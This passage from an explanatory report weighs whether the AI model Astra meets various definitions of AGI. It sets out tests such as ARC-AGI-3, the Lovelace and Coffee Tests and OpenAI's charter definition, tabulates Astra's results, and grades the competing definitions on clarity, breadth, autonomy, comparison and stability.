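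- The *Lovelace Test* requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it.
- The *Coffee Test*, attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee.
- The *Robot Student Test* requires a machine to attend university alongside people and earn a degree.
- The *Employment Test*, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, asks what share of ordinary paid jobs a machine can do. It is an early relative of the charter's definition.
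- The *Anytime Universal Intelligence Test* places a system in computer-generated environments and measures how well it adapts. It is designed to suit systems of very different speeds and abilities.

AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test may also be too easy to pass now, because developers can't explain much of what any large language model produces.

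AGI Society also cautions that an internal model, not Astra, generated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do, but weaker evidence about Astra. The distinction matters less under the charter, whose plural "systems" could include both models.

In the table, "not run" means that nobody appears to have published a result for Astra.

| Test or definition | Result for Astra | What it supports | What it leaves open |
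|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Astra learns short, unfamiliar games in few actions | How much similar practice it had, and whether it retains what it learns |
| The four work benchmarks | 41.4% to 72.6% | It completes many computer tasks by itself | How people would score, and how much paid work the tasks represent |
| Task length | 12 hours at 50%, 70 minutes at 80% | It sometimes finishes tasks that take a person more than a day | Whether it is reliable enough to work unsupervised |
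| OpenAI's charter | **Not run** | Nothing directly | Whether it outperforms people at most paid work |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | No ruling yet | Nothing until the judges decide | Whether it could pass eight of the ten |
| Turing's imitation game | **Not run** | Earlier models fooled judges in short conversations | Whether it could withstand long, expert questioning |
| Lovelace Test | **Not run** | Evidence from earlier models only | Whether any unexplained output should count |
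| Battery by Hendrycks and colleagues | **Not run** | Nothing directly | Its total score and its long-term memory |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | **Not run** | Nothing directly | Where it ranks among ordinary adults |
| Employment Test | **Not run** | Nothing directly | What share of jobs it can do |
| Coffee and Robot Student Tests | **Not run** | Nothing, since both involve robots | Whether it could control a robot well enough |

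Astra's best result is on a test built by critics of threshold definitions. There is much weaker evidence that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

Astra looks unlikely to get a full score on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, because the battery requires lasting memory. Huxiu notes that the shorthand Astra invented for each ARC-AGI-3 game was lost when the game ended, so nothing carried over to the next task. A person who had invented a useful notation would probably reuse it.

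### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones evaluates the definitions themselves by how well each could settle a public dispute. The five criteria are whether a definition provides a clear test, requires breadth that a claimant can't adjust afterwards, specifies how autonomous the system must be, identifies whom or what to compare the system with, and keeps the same meaning over time.

| Type of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
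|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human test battery (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

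No type gets the top grade on every criterion. Chollet's gets a lower grade for stability because ARC-AGI-2 was so much harder than ARC-AGI-1 that scores on the two aren't comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues' type gets the top grade for having a clear test because psychologists have standardised such tests for a century, but Aguilera Briones warns that this doesn't prove the tests measure the same thing in machines.

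The grades are one author's judgments, and no independent evaluators have tried to reproduce them. At least one grade is debatable: Aguilera Briones grades the charter "partial" on autonomy on the grounds that it states no position, yet its definition begins with "highly autonomous". A better reason for the grade would be that the definition doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be. The grades also depend on what a definition is for. One meant to trigger safety rules could reasonably be looser, because a false alarm might do less harm than a late warning.

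Brockman and Huang's statements didn't define AGI, so they can't be checked against any of the criteria and would do worse than anything in the table. A reader who wants to assess them has to supply a definition, and that choice largely determines the answer. For example, a reader who picks tasks at which Astra excels can conclude that it is an AGI, while one who uses the charter's definition can't yet conclude either way.

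Huxiu goes further and argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because a real AGI would end the argument. This doesn't follow. Aguilera Briones expects the disagreement to continue however capable AI becomes, because people disagree about which abilities matter. The San Diego philosophers and scientists who think AGI already exists often accept the same test results as critics who think it doesn't.

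Aguilera Briones also examines who controls each definition: who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may change it. Huxiu's complaint that the main definitions all come from the people building AGI applies to the charter, but not to the 2025 battery, which came from a group led by a non-profit research organisation. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and would benefit commercially if customers believed its model had met it. The independent panel would have provided an outside check, but the Microsoft contract has not required one since April 2026.
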